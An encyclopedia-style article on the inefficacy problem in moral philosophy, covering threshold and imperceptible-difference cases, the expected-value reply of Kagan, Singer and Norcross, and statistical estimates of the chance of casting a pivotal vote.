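# Threshold outcomes and whether one contributor makes an expected difference

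## The inefficacy problem

The inefficacy problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about outcomes that many people bring about together, although no one person seems to affect the result. It comes up with voting, pollution, overfishing and ordinary purchases. In a much-discussed example from *Do I Make a Difference?*, Shelly Kagan (2011) imagines a shopper at a supermarket's poultry counter. Kagan assumes that a factory-farmed chicken's suffering outweighs the shopper's pleasure in eating it. If customers bought several hundred thousand fewer chickens this week, the industry would raise far fewer of them. But the chickens on the counter are already dead, and the store will apparently order the same number next week whether or not this shopper buys one. The shopper concludes that buying the chicken harms no animal, and every other customer can reason the same way.

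Put generally, with "contribution" standing for whatever each person could do towards the result (here, leaving the chicken on the counter), the problem consists of three claims that all seem true:

- If enough people contribute, the outcome changes.
- No single contribution changes it.
- A person has reason to contribute only if the contribution makes a difference.

If no single contribution makes a difference, and people have a reason to contribute only if their contribution makes a difference, then nobody has a reason to contribute. This conclusion is hard to accept when enough contributions would prevent a great harm. Julia Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, sorts the replies by the claim they reject. Some philosophers argue that a single contribution does make a difference, or at least might. Others grant that it makes none and look for another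 reason to contribute. One can also accept the conclusion, but Nefsky does not count that as a solution.

People sometimes believe for bad reasons that their contribution changes nothing. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Nikhil Venkatesh, 2023) lists a few. Some people think the problem will still exist whatever they do, but many problems come in degrees. Climate change will happen in any case, but how much the climate changes is still open. Others think their effect is tiny because it is tiny compared with the problem, which confuses a small fraction with a small effect. Paying for one poor child's schooling hardly reduces global poverty, but it may transform that child's life. The inefficacy problem proper is what remains once these errors are set aside.

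### Why it troubles consequentialists, and others too

Consequentialism is the family of moral theories that judge actions by their consequences alone. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek gives the standard statement that the right action is the one with the best consequences. A consequentialist therefore judges an act by comparing what happens if someone performs it with what would have happened otherwise.

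Critics usually challenge consequentialists with cases where a harmful act produces the best result, such as a surgeon who kills one patient and uses the organs to save five. A consequentialist can defend the act because its results really are better, and only results matter under the theory. That defense doesn't help with buying a chicken, which seems wrong because of the suffering that follows when great numbers of people buy chickens. Yet the theory apparently gives no grounds for condemning any one purchase. This is why Kagan writes that consequentialism seems here to fail "even by its own lights". He thinks the appearance is misleading but concedes that a consequentialist has to explain it away.

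The blog post *When is Inefficacy Objectionable?* (2020) narrows the charge. A theory makes no mistake in implying that we should not bother if the good outcome really is beyond our power, or if contributing is as much a waste of effort for everyone together as it is for one person. The objection requires the theory to imply both that each person should not bother and that the group as a whole ought to act.

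Mark Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that rejecting consequentialism does not avoid the problem. Most deontological theories, which give a central place to rights and duties, still count effects on welfare among a person's reasons, and that reason is missing if the purchase has no such effects. The shopper does not directly violate anyone's rights either. A deontologist might say that buying the chicken makes the shopper complicit because the money supports the farm. Budolfson replies that if one sale does not change how many chickens the farm produces, then for the same reasons it does not change the farm's revenue, and so does not support the farm.

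A looser idea of complicity requires only some involvement in a harmful system, whether or not the wrongdoer benefits. Budolfson objects in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology* that this idea condemns far too much. Oil companies routinely violate people's rights, and nearly everything in a shop reached it on a vehicle that burns their fuel, so nearly every purchase would be wrong.

The argument about revenue depends on the premise that one purchase has no expected effect on production. If that premise is false, both the deontologist and the consequentialist recover the welfare-based reason. The objection to loose complicity does not depend on this premise.

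### Thresholds, pivotal contributions and expected differences

A *threshold* is the number of contributions at which the outcome changes. Kagan supposes, for simplicity, that the butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time 25 have sold. The thresholds in that shop are 25 sales, 50 sales, 75 sales and so on. (A purchase is a contribution to a bad outcome, and the definitions apply to good and bad outcomes alike.)

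A contribution is *pivotal* if the outcome would have been different without it. Suppose exactly 25 customers buy a chicken today. Every one of them is pivotal, because if any had stayed away there would have been 24 sales and no new crate. If 67 customers buy one, the butcher orders two crates and nobody is pivotal. This is true even of the customer who took the 50th chicken and so prompted the second order, because the order depends on the day's total and not on her place in the queue. Had she gone home without it, the next customer would have made the 50th purchase, and the day would have ended on 66 sales, still enough for two crates.

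Contributors rarely know the total in advance, so they have to weigh each possible situation by its probability. The *expected difference* of a contribution is the sum of *p*ᵢ × *d*ᵢ over all possible situations, where *p*ᵢ is the probability of situation *i* and *d*ᵢ is the change the contribution makes to the value of the outcome there. Venkatesh gives the example of a gun with only one loaded chamber. If the gun has six chambers, aiming it at someone and pulling the trigger has a one-in-six chance of killing them, so the expected difference is one sixth of a death. A consequentialist condemns the act even though it will most likely do no harm.

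Two further quantities are per-person shares of what the group does. Derek Parfit's case Drops of Water, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), illustrates both. Ten thousand men lie in a desert, suffering from thirst. Ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart that will take it to the men and share it evenly among them. If most of them pour, the men's suffering ends. The *proportional value* of a contribution is the value at stake divided by the number of possible contributors. Here that is the relief of 10,000 men divided by 10,000 people, or one man's relief each. The *average effect* is the combined effect of the actual contributions divided by their number. If 8,000 people pour, and 8,000 pints are enough to relieve everyone, the average effect of a pint is the relief of 1.25 men. The two figures are equal when everybody contributes.

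Neither figure measures the difference a person's own pint makes. Both come from dividing up a total, which would be the same even if her pint were surplus. Kagan and several other consequentialists defend the expected-value reply, which holds that a small chance of being pivotal, multiplied by the large value at stake, gives a contribution an expected difference close to its proportional value or average effect. For example, a shopper might have a 1-in-25 chance of affecting 25 chickens, which is an expected effect of one chicken.

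### Triggering cases and imperceptible-difference cases

Whether that reply is available depends on how the individual acts combine. Kagan describes a fishing village that lives off a small lake. As long as each fisher keeps to a fixed catch, the stock renews itself and the village can live off it indefinitely. One extra fish seems to make no difference to the stock's ability to recover, but if several dozen villagers each take one, the population crashes and the village suffers. Kagan's explanation is that extra fish are harmless up to some unknown point, after which one more leaves the stock too small to recover. In a *triggering case* like this, most contributions change nothing, but reaching the threshold changes a great deal. After the crash, each villager can say that his extra fish was very probably not decisive, but he cannot rule out that it was.

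His other example is a torture machine with a thousand identical switches, each controlled by a different person. The victim feels nothing when every switch is off and is in tremendous pain when all of them are on, though the machine does his body no lasting damage. Each switch raises the current by an amount much too small for him to feel, however many are already on, so he cannot tell 778 switches from 777. (If a thousand steps seem too few for this, Kagan suggests ten thousand or a million.) This is an *imperceptible-difference case*. Unlike most of the extra fish, every switch has an effect, since it adds to the current. But the current matters morally only because of the pain, and turning on one switch seems to leave the pain unchanged.

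The expected-value reply can apply to the lake case because each villager has a small chance of doing enormous damage. In the machine case, as Kagan describes it, the chance of making a morally relevant difference is zero, so the expected difference is also zero and gives no reason to act differently, however much suffering is at stake. Kagan responds that no such machine is possible, but Nefsky disputes this.

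It is often unclear whether a case involves triggering or imperceptible differences. Kagan imagines thousands of factories with smokestacks so tall that nobody breathes in more than one molecule of poison from any one of them. This may be a triggering case even though it sounds like one of imperceptible differences, because a body might tolerate the poison up to a certain number of molecules and fall ill at the next. If the smoke is harmless and only darkens the sky, imperceptible differences seems the better description. Kagan suspects that many cases people describe as imperceptible differences are really triggering cases, and that many others are mixtures. He does not try to classify particular examples, and classifying real ones will usually require facts about fish stocks or toxicology.

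### How it differs from free riding

The inefficacy problem often occurs alongside free riding and is easily confused with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, a free rider problem arises when each member of a group has an incentive not to contribute, which threatens the efficient production of something they would all benefit from. David Hume described one in 1739–40, in which two neighbours can easily agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse and "would lay the whole burden on others". The obstacle is a conflict of interests, which penalties can remove by making people worse off if they don't contribute.

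The inefficacy problem would remain even if everyone were perfectly altruistic. The people with water in Drops of Water gain nothing from the relief of the thirsty men, so they cannot be free riding on it. Suppose each cares about those men as much as about herself. She would gladly give up her pint if it eased anyone's thirst, but one pint shared among ten thousand men is about a drop each, and she doubts that a drop eases anything. A fine for keeping the pint would get her to put it in the cart, but it would not answer her doubt. Nefsky (2023) makes the same point about climate change in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*. A driver's worry about climate change, however great, gives her no evident reason to skip a car trip if skipping it helps nobody.

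Some cases involve both free riding and inefficacy, as when a passenger sneaks onto the subway because she thinks her three-dollar fare will not affect the service. Individual carbon emissions may involve only inefficacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that they pose no free rider problem because the costs fall mainly on younger and future poor people, so today's old and rich emitters would not have been better off if they had all emitted less.

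Inefficacy also differs from inevitability. Nefsky varies Drops of Water by adding a machine that will fill the cart to the top whatever anyone pours in. Even all ten thousand pints together would then make no difference, whereas in an inefficacy problem enough contributions would change the outcome.

A related difficulty is pre-emption, where someone else will act if one person doesn't. In Bernard Williams's example, a chemist, George, can refuse a job in chemical weapons research, but another scientist will then take it and do the same work. Nefsky treats George's situation as a separate problem, because the harm will happen anyway. Venkatesh counts it as a form of inefficacy, and one that is common in markets. For example, a clothing manufacturer that improves conditions for its workers may lose its orders to a harsher rival. On either view, a contribution can make a difference only to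 the extent that it adds to the total instead of replacing someone else's.

### Origins of the debate

The modern discussion goes back to Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. Glover compared voting with pushing a car uphill when eight people are present and six are enough. If two people sit by, the other six have to push harder, which is unfair to those six, but "no-one has to vote harder because I do not vote". He concluded that fairness could not explain why one should vote.

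The best-known examples of the problem come from the third chapter of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, including the one that Kagan's torture machine is based on. Parfit proposed that an act which harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. He soon gave this up, writing in the rough draft *What We Together Do* (1988) that he had been mistaken and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we together do. Peter Singer in 1980 and Alastair Norcross in 2004 applied the expected-value reply to eating meat. Kagan's 2011 paper, which he describes as a long-delayed reaction to Parfit's chapter, extended the reply into a general defence of consequentialism. Nefsky published a response to Kagan's paper the same year.

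Kagan first sets aside several other proposals. One is to ask "what if everyone did that?", which makes an act wrong because of what would happen if everybody did it, even when the act itself has no bad results. Another assigns duties to the group, which leaves it unclear what any one member must do, especially when the group's duty conflicts with her own. A third credits each of *n* people with 1/*n* of the result. If five rescuers together save 25 lives, each gets credit for five, even if four rescuers would have been enough and the fifth could have saved someone else.

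## The expected-value reply and when its arithmetic holds

The expected-value reply keeps the usual consequentialist test and applies it to people who do not know how many others will act. Singer (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism*, used it to repair an argument from his book *Animal Liberation*. He had assumed in the book that each new vegetarian lowers the demand for meat and so reduces the number of animals that farms breed. Critics objected that losing one customer among millions is too small a change to have this effect. One critic, Peter Wenz, pointed out that below certain thresholds a change in demand does not affect price, profit or production.

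Singer granted this, but noted that if there are thresholds, a large enough number of vegetarians must cross one. Perhaps for every 10,000 vegetarians there is one fewer chicken unit of 20,000 birds. He did not know the true figure, but he thought some series of thresholds must determine how many factory farms exist. One more vegetarian then makes no difference unless she happens to bring demand below the level at which a new farm would have opened. Singer argued that, for a utilitarian, this does not weaken her reason to be vegetarian, because a 1-in-10,000 chance of saving 100,000 chickens is as good as saving ten for certain. He attached an important condition, that the reason keeps its strength "as long as I have no idea" whether my decision is the one that crosses the threshold.

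### The argument step by step

Norcross (2004), in *Puppies, Pigs, and People*, gives a fuller version. He supposes that 250 million Americans eat 25 chickens a year each. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. If all of them gave up chicken, the industry would stop raising billions of birds. It must therefore respond to some number of people far short of 250 million.
2. Suppose it responds each time another 10,000 people give up chicken, and cuts production by what those people used to eat, which is 250,000 birds a year.
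3. A person who gives up chicken has a 1-in-10,000 chance of triggering such a cut.
4. A 1-in-10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds a year is an expected 25 birds a year, exactly the number she used to eat.
5. People should judge a risky act by its expected results, so her reason to give up chicken is as strong as if she were certain to spare 25 birds a year.

The figure of 10,000 is a guess, and Norcross says its accuracy doesn't matter. If the industry responded only to groups of 50,000, her chance would be five times smaller and the cut five times larger. He supports step 5 by appealing to ordinary attitudes to risk. People would be outraged if an airline knowingly flew a plane for a week without working oxygen masks, even though the chance that the masks would save anyone that week is far below 1 in 10,000.

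The argument depends mostly on step 3, which the first two steps do not imply. Norcross himself mentions that her chance is zero if it is certain that fewer than 10,000 people will ever give up chicken. Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, reconstruct the argument with a looser premise, that the mere possibility of making a significant difference makes abstaining the better choice in expectation. They rightly reject that premise, since a possibility can be too improbable to outweigh the pleasure of a meal. Norcross's numbers avoid this problem only because he puts the probability at 1 in 10,000.

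He also suggests that a new vegetarian may make a difference even if she does not complete a group of 10,000, because the next cut then comes sooner. If, for illustration, 100,000 people give up chicken each year, the industry makes ten cuts a year. One extra vegetarian brings each later cut forward by a hundred-thousandth of a year, or about five minutes, which spares 2.5 birds. With ten cuts a year, that makes 25 birds a year, the same answer as before. But this assumes that farms react within minutes. If they review production once a month, the five minutes matter only when the threshold would otherwise have been reached just after a review, so she again has a small chance of a larger effect.

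### Why the final total matters

Kagan applies the same reasoning to his butcher. He imagines a light above the counter that shows yellow when the next sale will trigger an order and green when it won't. One customer in 25 arrives when the light is yellow. Real shops have no such light, so a customer knows only that she has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds.

Kagan then corrects this, because a purchase can trigger an order without being pivotal, as the 50th one did on the day with 67 sales. A purchase is pivotal only if the day's final total is an exact multiple of 25, whatever the customer's place in the queue. A customer with no special information has to regard totals that are 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 24 over a multiple of 25 as equally likely. Her chance of being pivotal is therefore still 1 in 25, and the expected effect is one bird.

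The correction leaves the number unchanged but changes which information would alter it. The customer learns little from counting the people ahead of her, because she would need to know how many chickens the shop will sell by closing time. Kagan imagines that a group called the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption phones to tell her that the butcher orders at multiples of 25 and that other customers will buy 66 chickens today. Her purchase would bring the total to 67 and have no effect on the order. Kagan accepts that consequentialism then gives her no reason to refrain, apart from any influence she has on what other people eat, but he regards such cases as rare. If the caller instead told her that other customers would buy 74 chickens, her reason to refrain would be much stronger, because her purchase would be certain to add a whole crate.

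The simpler analysis is better in some triggering cases. Kagan notes that each act may have its own fixed chance of setting off a bad result, whatever anyone else does. For example, each campfire in a dry forest might have a 1-in-10,000 chance of starting a wildfire, however many other people are camping there.

### The general formula

Let *K* be the number of other people who contribute, and let *v*(*k*) be the value of the outcome when there are *k* contributions in all. If *k* others contribute, one more contribution changes the value from *v*(*k*) to *v*(*k* + 1). Its expected difference is

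Σ P(*K* = *k*) × [*v*(*k* + 1) − *v*(*k*)],

where the sum runs over every possible number of other contributors. Now suppose that there is a single threshold, *T*, and that reaching it is worth *V*. The term in square brackets is zero except when exactly *T* − 1 others contribute, so the formula reduces to

*V* × P(*K* = *T* − 1).

The reply then depends on the probability that a single act triggers the harm. Kagan's formula for the simplest case sets this at 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of people who act. If their acts together do harm *B* and bring benefits *g*, each act has an expected harm of *B*/*n* and a benefit of *g*/*n*. Each act is therefore bad on balance whenever the whole practice is. Consequentialists want this result, but it rests on Kagan's assumption that the probability is 1/*n*, which the formula does not justify.

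Allan Gibbard made a point in 1971, quoted by Budolfson, that helps to show when the assumption is correct. Discussing people who cheat by using gas when the supply is under strain, he noted that the effect of *n* cheats together is the sum of the effect of one cheat when nobody else cheats, the effect of another when one person already cheats, and so on. In the notation above, the steps from *v*(0) to *v*(1), from *v*(1) to *v*(2) and onwards add up to *v*(*n*) − *v*(0), so the average step is the total effect divided by *n*. If *n* is the number of possible contributors, and the number of others who contribute is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *n* − 1, the expected difference a contribution makes is exactly this average, which is its proportional value. This holds for any *v*, whether the value rises in one jump at a threshold or in thousands of small steps.

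The formula also assumes that the others' total stays the same whichever choice the contributor makes. This is false in Venkatesh's pre-emption cases. If there is a 40% chance that another customer buys the chicken she leaves behind, and that chance does not depend on the day's sales, then her expected difference falls by 40%. The values also have to be finite. Hedden argues in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that expected value cannot settle some triggering cases because they involve infinities.

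### Repeated thresholds

Kagan's butcher has a threshold at every multiple of 25. The expected effect of a purchase is 25 chickens multiplied by the probability that the day's total, including that purchase, is a multiple of 25. This comes to one chicken if the shopper thinks the total is equally likely to fall at each position between one threshold and the next, even if the shopper thinks some totals are more likely than others.

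This is a much weaker requirement. Suppose other customers' purchases follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of about 300 and a standard deviation of 25, so that about two thirds of days fall within 25 sales of the mean. A total of 300 is far more likely than one of 400, yet the expected effect of one more purchase is one chicken to several decimal places. With a standard deviation of 12.5, it is still within 2% of one chicken. The expected effect changes much only when the shopper can forecast sales to within a small fraction of a crate. With a standard deviation of 5, it is about two chickens if her forecast is a multiple of 25 and about 0.2 if her forecast is halfway between two multiples.

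The size of the order also has to match the distance between thresholds. Kagan expects this because a butcher who consistently ordered too few chickens would run out, while one who ordered too many would be left with rotting stock. The butcher therefore orders roughly *T* chickens after roughly *T* sales, whatever the number *T* is. Part of the reply's appeal is that the shopper need not know *T*, because a 1-in-*T* chance of affecting *T* chickens always gives an expected effect of one chicken. According to McMullen and Halteman's (2018) summary of the consequentialist claim in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, the expected or average impact of a purchase is predictable even though its actual impact is uncertain.

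Kagan admits that his shop example is too simple, because a butcher orders from a supplier, who calls the farm only after enough butchers have ordered. Adding stages need not change the expected effect. If the farm raises another 1,000 birds for every 40 crates of 25, a purchase has a 1-in-25 chance of adding a crate, and that crate has a 1-in-40 chance of adding 1,000 birds, so the expected effect is still one bird. But the calculation requires an even spread at both stages, and Budolfson denies that real supply chains provide it, because they contain buffers.

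Aylsworth and Pham apply a similar model to the American burger chain In-N-Out. A steer yields about 570 pounds of beef, enough for 4,560 two-ounce burgers, or 4,104 if a tenth is wasted. The chain cannot slaughter part of a steer, so it divides the day's burgers by 4,104 and rounds up. With ten million customers a day, each buying one burger, it needs 2,436.6 steers and slaughters 2,437. One customer makes a difference only if his burger pushes the number past a whole steer, which has a probability of 1 in 4,104. This probability does not depend on the number of customers, so a customer at a chain ten times the size would have the same chance of affecting one steer. The model leaves out much of a real market, because it assumes that In-N-Out raises and slaughters its own cattle and does not react to outside economic events.

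The model supports the arithmetic of the reply, but Aylsworth and Pham use it to argue that expected value cannot justify a general rule against eating meat. They write that a man who eats one burger every Friday for thirty years is highly unlikely ever to affect a steer. But by their own figures, each burger has a 1-in-4,104 chance of doing so, which gives him about a 32% chance of affecting at least one steer over roughly 1,560 burgers. They also find it odd that so much depends on the size of the animal. A chicken feeds only two or three people, so if the chain sold chicken sandwiches, giving up one a week would spare a bird about every other week. A defender of the reply can accept this result, because a chicken sandwich uses a much larger share of an animal than a burger does.

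Another of Harris and Galvin's examples, in *‘Pass the Cocoamone, Please’* (2012), shows a limit of the reply. It builds on Norcross's fictional chemical that makes chocolate taste better, which manufacturers obtain by torturing puppies. One company tortures a puppy for every 10 desserts it sells, and a more efficient one does so for every 100,000. A purchase from the efficient company is 10,000 times less likely to trigger harm, but the harm triggered is still the torture of one puppy. The expected harm of buying a dessert there is therefore a hundred-thousandth of a puppy's suffering. This equals the average harm per dessert, so the reply's arithmetic holds, but that harm may be too small to outweigh what the customer gains. Harris and Galvin think this is common with meat.

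### A single threshold

When there is only one threshold, the contributor needs to know how likely it is that the others stop exactly one short of it. Suppose 10,000 people could each give to an appeal, which succeeds if at least *T* of them give, and success is worth 1,000,000 units. The proportional value of a contribution is then 100 units. The table below shows the expected difference when the contributor regards every number of other givers as equally likely, and when she expects about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 500.

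| Her estimate of how many others give | Threshold | Chance of being pivotal | Expected difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number equally likely | Any from 1 to 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Normal, mean 5,000, standard deviation 500 | 5,000 | about 1 in 1,250 | about 800 |
| Same | 6,000 | about 1 in 9,200 | about 110 |
| Same | 6,500 | about 1 in 110,000 | about 9 |
| Same | 8,000 | about 1 in 80 billion | about 0.00001 |

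The number of people and the value at stake are the same in every row, yet the expected difference ranges from eight times the proportional value to almost nothing. It is higher than 100 when the threshold is within about two standard deviations of her forecast (roughly 4,000 to 6,000), and it falls quickly outside that range.

These differences can decide whether she should give. Suppose giving costs each person 50 units. With a threshold of 5,000, her expected difference of 800 units is sixteen times the cost. With a threshold of 6,500, her expected difference is about 9 units, well below the cost. Yet the group clearly ought to act even then, because 6,500 contributions would cost 325,000 units in total and produce a result worth 1,000,000. The inefficacy problem therefore returns, even though this is a triggering case and she has some chance of being pivotal.

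The spread of the forecast matters as well as its centre. If she still expects about 5,000 givers but with a standard deviation of 2,000, the expected differences for thresholds of 5,000, 6,500 and 8,000 are about 200, 150 and 65 units, all fairly close to the proportional value. If the standard deviation is only 50, the expected difference is about 8,000 units for a threshold of 5,000 and practically zero for a threshold of 5,500. Statistical models of elections are meant to estimate this spread for votes.

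The figure of 0.00001 may be far off because it depends on the extreme tail of a bell curve, where a small doubt about the forecast can affect the result more than the forecast itself. If the contributor thinks there is a 1% chance that her forecast is worthless and that any total is equally likely, this alone adds 1 unit to the expected difference. That makes it about 100,000 times larger than the figure in the table, though still only a hundredth of the proportional value.

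### Blurred and unknown thresholds

Few thresholds are as exact as those in these examples. Kagan's butcher may order another crate when he notices that about 25 chickens have gone. The appeal's organisers might go ahead with slightly too little money, or fail with slightly more than they expected to need. Suppose that the appeal's chance of success rises evenly from zero at 4,900 gifts to certainty at 5,100. Each gift in that range then raises the chance of success by 1 in 200, without deciding the outcome alone. Under the forecast of 5,000 gifts with a standard deviation of 500, the total has about a 16% chance of falling in this range. The expected difference from one gift is therefore about 793 units, compared with 798 for a sharp threshold at 5,000.

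Blurring the threshold changes little here because every total in the range is about equally likely, but a much wider blur can change the answer considerably. If the chance of success rises evenly between 6,000 and 10,000 gifts, the expected difference is about 6 units, compared with only 0.00001 for a sharp threshold at 8,000, the middle of that range. The result is larger because the wide range extends down to totals that have a realistic chance of occurring.

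The same calculation applies when the threshold is sharp but the contributor does not know where it is. If she thinks it is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10,000, and her forecast of the others' gifts tells her nothing about where it is, then the expected difference is exactly 100 units, however precise the forecast. This is because, however many others give, there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the next gift is the one that reaches the threshold. Singer's condition of having "no idea" can therefore be met through ignorance of either the total or the threshold. Someone with good information about both can estimate the distance between them, and then has no general reason to expect her contribution to be worth its proportional value.

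## Estimating the chance of being pivotal: elections

In an election between two candidates, everyone knows that the threshold is half the votes. A voter is uncertain only about how others will vote, and polls and past results give her some evidence about that. Researchers have therefore modelled the chance of being pivotal more thoroughly for elections than for chicken orders or fish stocks, and have checked the models against data. Even so, estimates for American presidential elections range from about 1 in a million to less than 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹, mostly because they differ in one assumption about how well anyone can predict the vote.

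A vote can change the result in two ways. If the other votes split evenly, the vote breaks the tie. If they leave the voter's candidate one vote behind, the vote creates a tie, which a coin toss might then settle. Either way, it raises her candidate's chance of winning by one half. Let *V* be the value of having the better candidate win, and *d* the chance that her vote breaks or creates a tie. The expected difference her vote makes is then ½ × *V* × *d*.

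### Votes as coin flips

A simple way to estimate *d* is to treat each vote as an independent flip of a coin that lands for one candidate with a known probability *r*, called its bias. With *n* other voters, where *n* is even and large, the chance of a tie is approximately

√(2/(π*n*)) × [4*r*(1 − *r*)]^(*n*/2).

If *r* is exactly ½, the part in square brackets equals 1, and the chance of a tie falls only in proportion to 1/√*n*. For a million voters, it is about 1 in 1,250. If *r* is 0.505, the part in brackets is 0.9999, but the formula raises it to the power *n*/2, so the chance of a tie among a million voters drops to about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁵.

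In *The Ethics of Voting* (2011), Jason Brennan applied this model to an election with 122,293,322 voters, the number in the 2004 US presidential election. Each voter has a 50.5% chance of supporting the better candidate, whose victory would be worth $33 billion to the public. The expected value of a vote for her is then $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰. This leaves out the factor of one half for ties, which hardly matters at this scale. Brennan concluded that the benefit of changing the outcome cannot justify the trouble of voting, even when the stakes are very high. *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (Barnett 2020) examines this example in detail.

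Barnett shows that the figure is very sensitive to the assumed chance that each voter supports the better candidate. If that chance is 50% instead of 50.5%, a vote is worth about $1.19 million in the same model. He also calculates that the other candidate in the original example, who is only one point behind, has a chance of winning or tying of less than 8.84 × 10⁻²⁶⁵³, which is about as likely as winning a one-in-a-million lottery 442 times in a row. Those odds are implausibly low for a candidate one point behind in the polls.

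The model goes wrong because independent coin flips even out. With 122 million flips of a coin whose bias is known, the standard deviation of the final vote share is only about 0.0045 percentage points. An expected share of 50.5% is therefore more than 100 standard deviations above 50%, which makes the result almost certain under the model.

### When nobody knows the bias exactly

In practice, forecasters do not know *r*. Before the 2024 election, the forecasting site 538 noted that polls had overestimated Democrats by an average of 3 to 4 points in both 2016 and 2020. A poll average of 50.5% is therefore compatible with a range of true values, and a sensible model spreads its probability over that range.

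This also means the votes are no longer independent from the forecaster's point of view. If the first thousand ballots favour one candidate more than expected, the forecaster has reason to expect the same of the rest. With more votes, the randomness of individual votes averages out, but the forecast error they share does not.

In a large electorate, the shared error accounts for nearly all the uncertainty. The chance of a tie is then approximately *f*(½)/*n*, where *f*(½) is the height of the forecast's probability curve at a vote share of one half. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) give this formula in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* and trace versions of the 1/*n* result to work from 1975 and 1981. The table applies the formula to a million voters, with a small correction where the randomness of individual votes still matters.

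| What the forecaster believes about *r* | Chance of a tie among 1,000,000 voters |
|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | about 1 in 1,250 |
| Exactly 50.5% | about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| 50.5%, standard deviation 0.1 points | about 1 in 62 million |
| 50.5%, standard deviation 0.5 points | about 1 in 21,000 |
| 50.5%, standard deviation 2 points | about 1 in 52,000 |
| 50.5%, standard deviation 5 points | about 1 in 126,000 |

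Even a standard deviation of a tenth of a point in the forecast, far more precise than any poll, raises the chance from 10⁻²⁵ to 1 in 62 million. Once the forecast is realistically uncertain, the exact standard deviation matters much less, and raising it from 2 points to 5 lowers the chance by a factor of only about 2.4. In Brennan's own election, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the chance is about 1 in 6.3 million and a vote is worth about $2,600.

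Under the formula, the expected difference is ½ × *f*(½) × *V*/*n*, while the proportional value is *V*/*n* when everyone votes. In the example with a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected difference is nearly ten times the proportional value. The chance of a tie falls in proportion to 1/*n* as the electorate grows, but the value at stake usually grows with the number of people affected, so the expected difference stays about the same.

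Election results support the 1/*n* rule. Gelman and colleagues found that in presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, percentage margins in the states shrank only slightly as the number of voters *n* grew, in proportion to *n* to the power −0.16. If votes were flips of a fair coin, the power would be −0.5, and large states would have much closer elections than small ones. The decline was also slight in elections for state legislatures and Congress and in European national elections. Gelman and colleagues conclude that the chance of a decisive (pivotal) vote falls roughly as *n* to the power −0.9, which is close to 1/*n*.

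They then ran a simulation to find out why the coin-flip model fails. They took the presidential vote in each congressional district, removed each year's national swing, and randomly grouped the districts into artificial states. The exponent was −0.494, almost exactly what the coin-flip model predicts. The model therefore works once the swings that move many voters together are removed, but real elections always have them.

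In a 2012 blog post, *On the probability of being decisive*, Brennan granted that statistical estimates like Gelman's might be right and the formula wrong. He said his case did not need the formula, because he had a separate objection to the argument for a duty to vote. He also complained that he had not seen Gelman explain where the other models go wrong. The 2004 paper does explain where the fair-coin version goes wrong, and Barnett's calculation of the underdog's chances explains where Brennan's version does.

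### A lower bound that needs no detailed model

A voter who doesn't trust any particular forecasting model can still get a lower bound on the chance of a tie from a short proof by the philosopher Toby Ord. Gelman discusses it in the blog post *A new argument for estimating the probability*. The proof uses only the number of voters and the underdog's chance of winning. It assumes that the distribution of vote shares has a single peak, meaning that results never become more likely as they get further from the most likely one in either direction.

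Suppose there are *n* other voters, with *n* even, and the underdog wins with probability *p*.

1. The underdog can win in *n*/2 ways, by getting *n*/2 + 1 votes, *n*/2 + 2 votes and so on up to *n*. The favourite can also win in *n*/2 ways, and there is one possible tie.
2. A distribution with a single peak cannot have peaks on both sides of the tie. On at least one side, then, results do not become less likely as they get closer to the tie, and the tie is at least as likely as any of them.
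3. The results on that side have a total probability of at least *p*. If it is the underdog's side, the total is *p*, and if it is the favourite's side, the total is at least as large.
4. The average probability of the *n*/2 results on that side is therefore at least 2*p*/*n*. Since the tie is at least as likely as each of them, its probability is also at least 2*p*/*n*.

The bound is about 1/*n* if the candidates have equal chances, 1/(5*n*) if the underdog has a 10% chance, and 1/(50*n*) if the underdog has a 1% chance. Brennan's tiny figure is consistent with this because his model also gives the underdog practically no chance. But someone who thinks the underdog has a 10% chance, and whose forecast has one peak, cannot consistently accept a figure like his.

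The floor is often far below the actual chance because it treats every result on one side as equally likely, including those where a candidate gets almost no votes. If there are a million voters and the favorite is forecast to get 50.5% of the vote, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the underdog has about a 40% chance of winning. The floor is then about 1 in 1.25 million, while the actual chance of being pivotal is about 1 in 52,000.

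The same reasoning applies to other single thresholds. The appeal to 10,000 people has a forecast of about 5,000 givers, with a standard deviation of 500. If it needs 6,000 gifts, its chance of success is about 2.3%. That 2.3% is spread over about 4,000 possible totals, which become less likely the further they are above the threshold. The chance of being pivotal must therefore be at least 0.023/4,000, or about 1 in 175,000. Under the normal curve, it is about 1 in 9,200. A contributor who can roughly estimate the appeal's chance of success can therefore calculate a minimum for her chance of being pivotal.

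### Barnett's argument for voting

Barnett reached a similar bound independently and used it to argue that voting is often worth the cost for someone who cares about everyone's interests equally. Let *N* be the number of citizens, *b* the average benefit per citizen of electing the better candidate, and *c* the cost of voting. He gives two conditions that together make voting worthwhile:

- Stakes condition: *b* is more than twice *c*.
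- Chances condition: *d* is at least 1/*N*.

The total value at stake is *b* × *N*, so the expected difference is ½ × *b* × *N* × *d*. The chances condition makes this at least ½ × *b*, and the stakes condition makes ½ × *b* greater than *c*.

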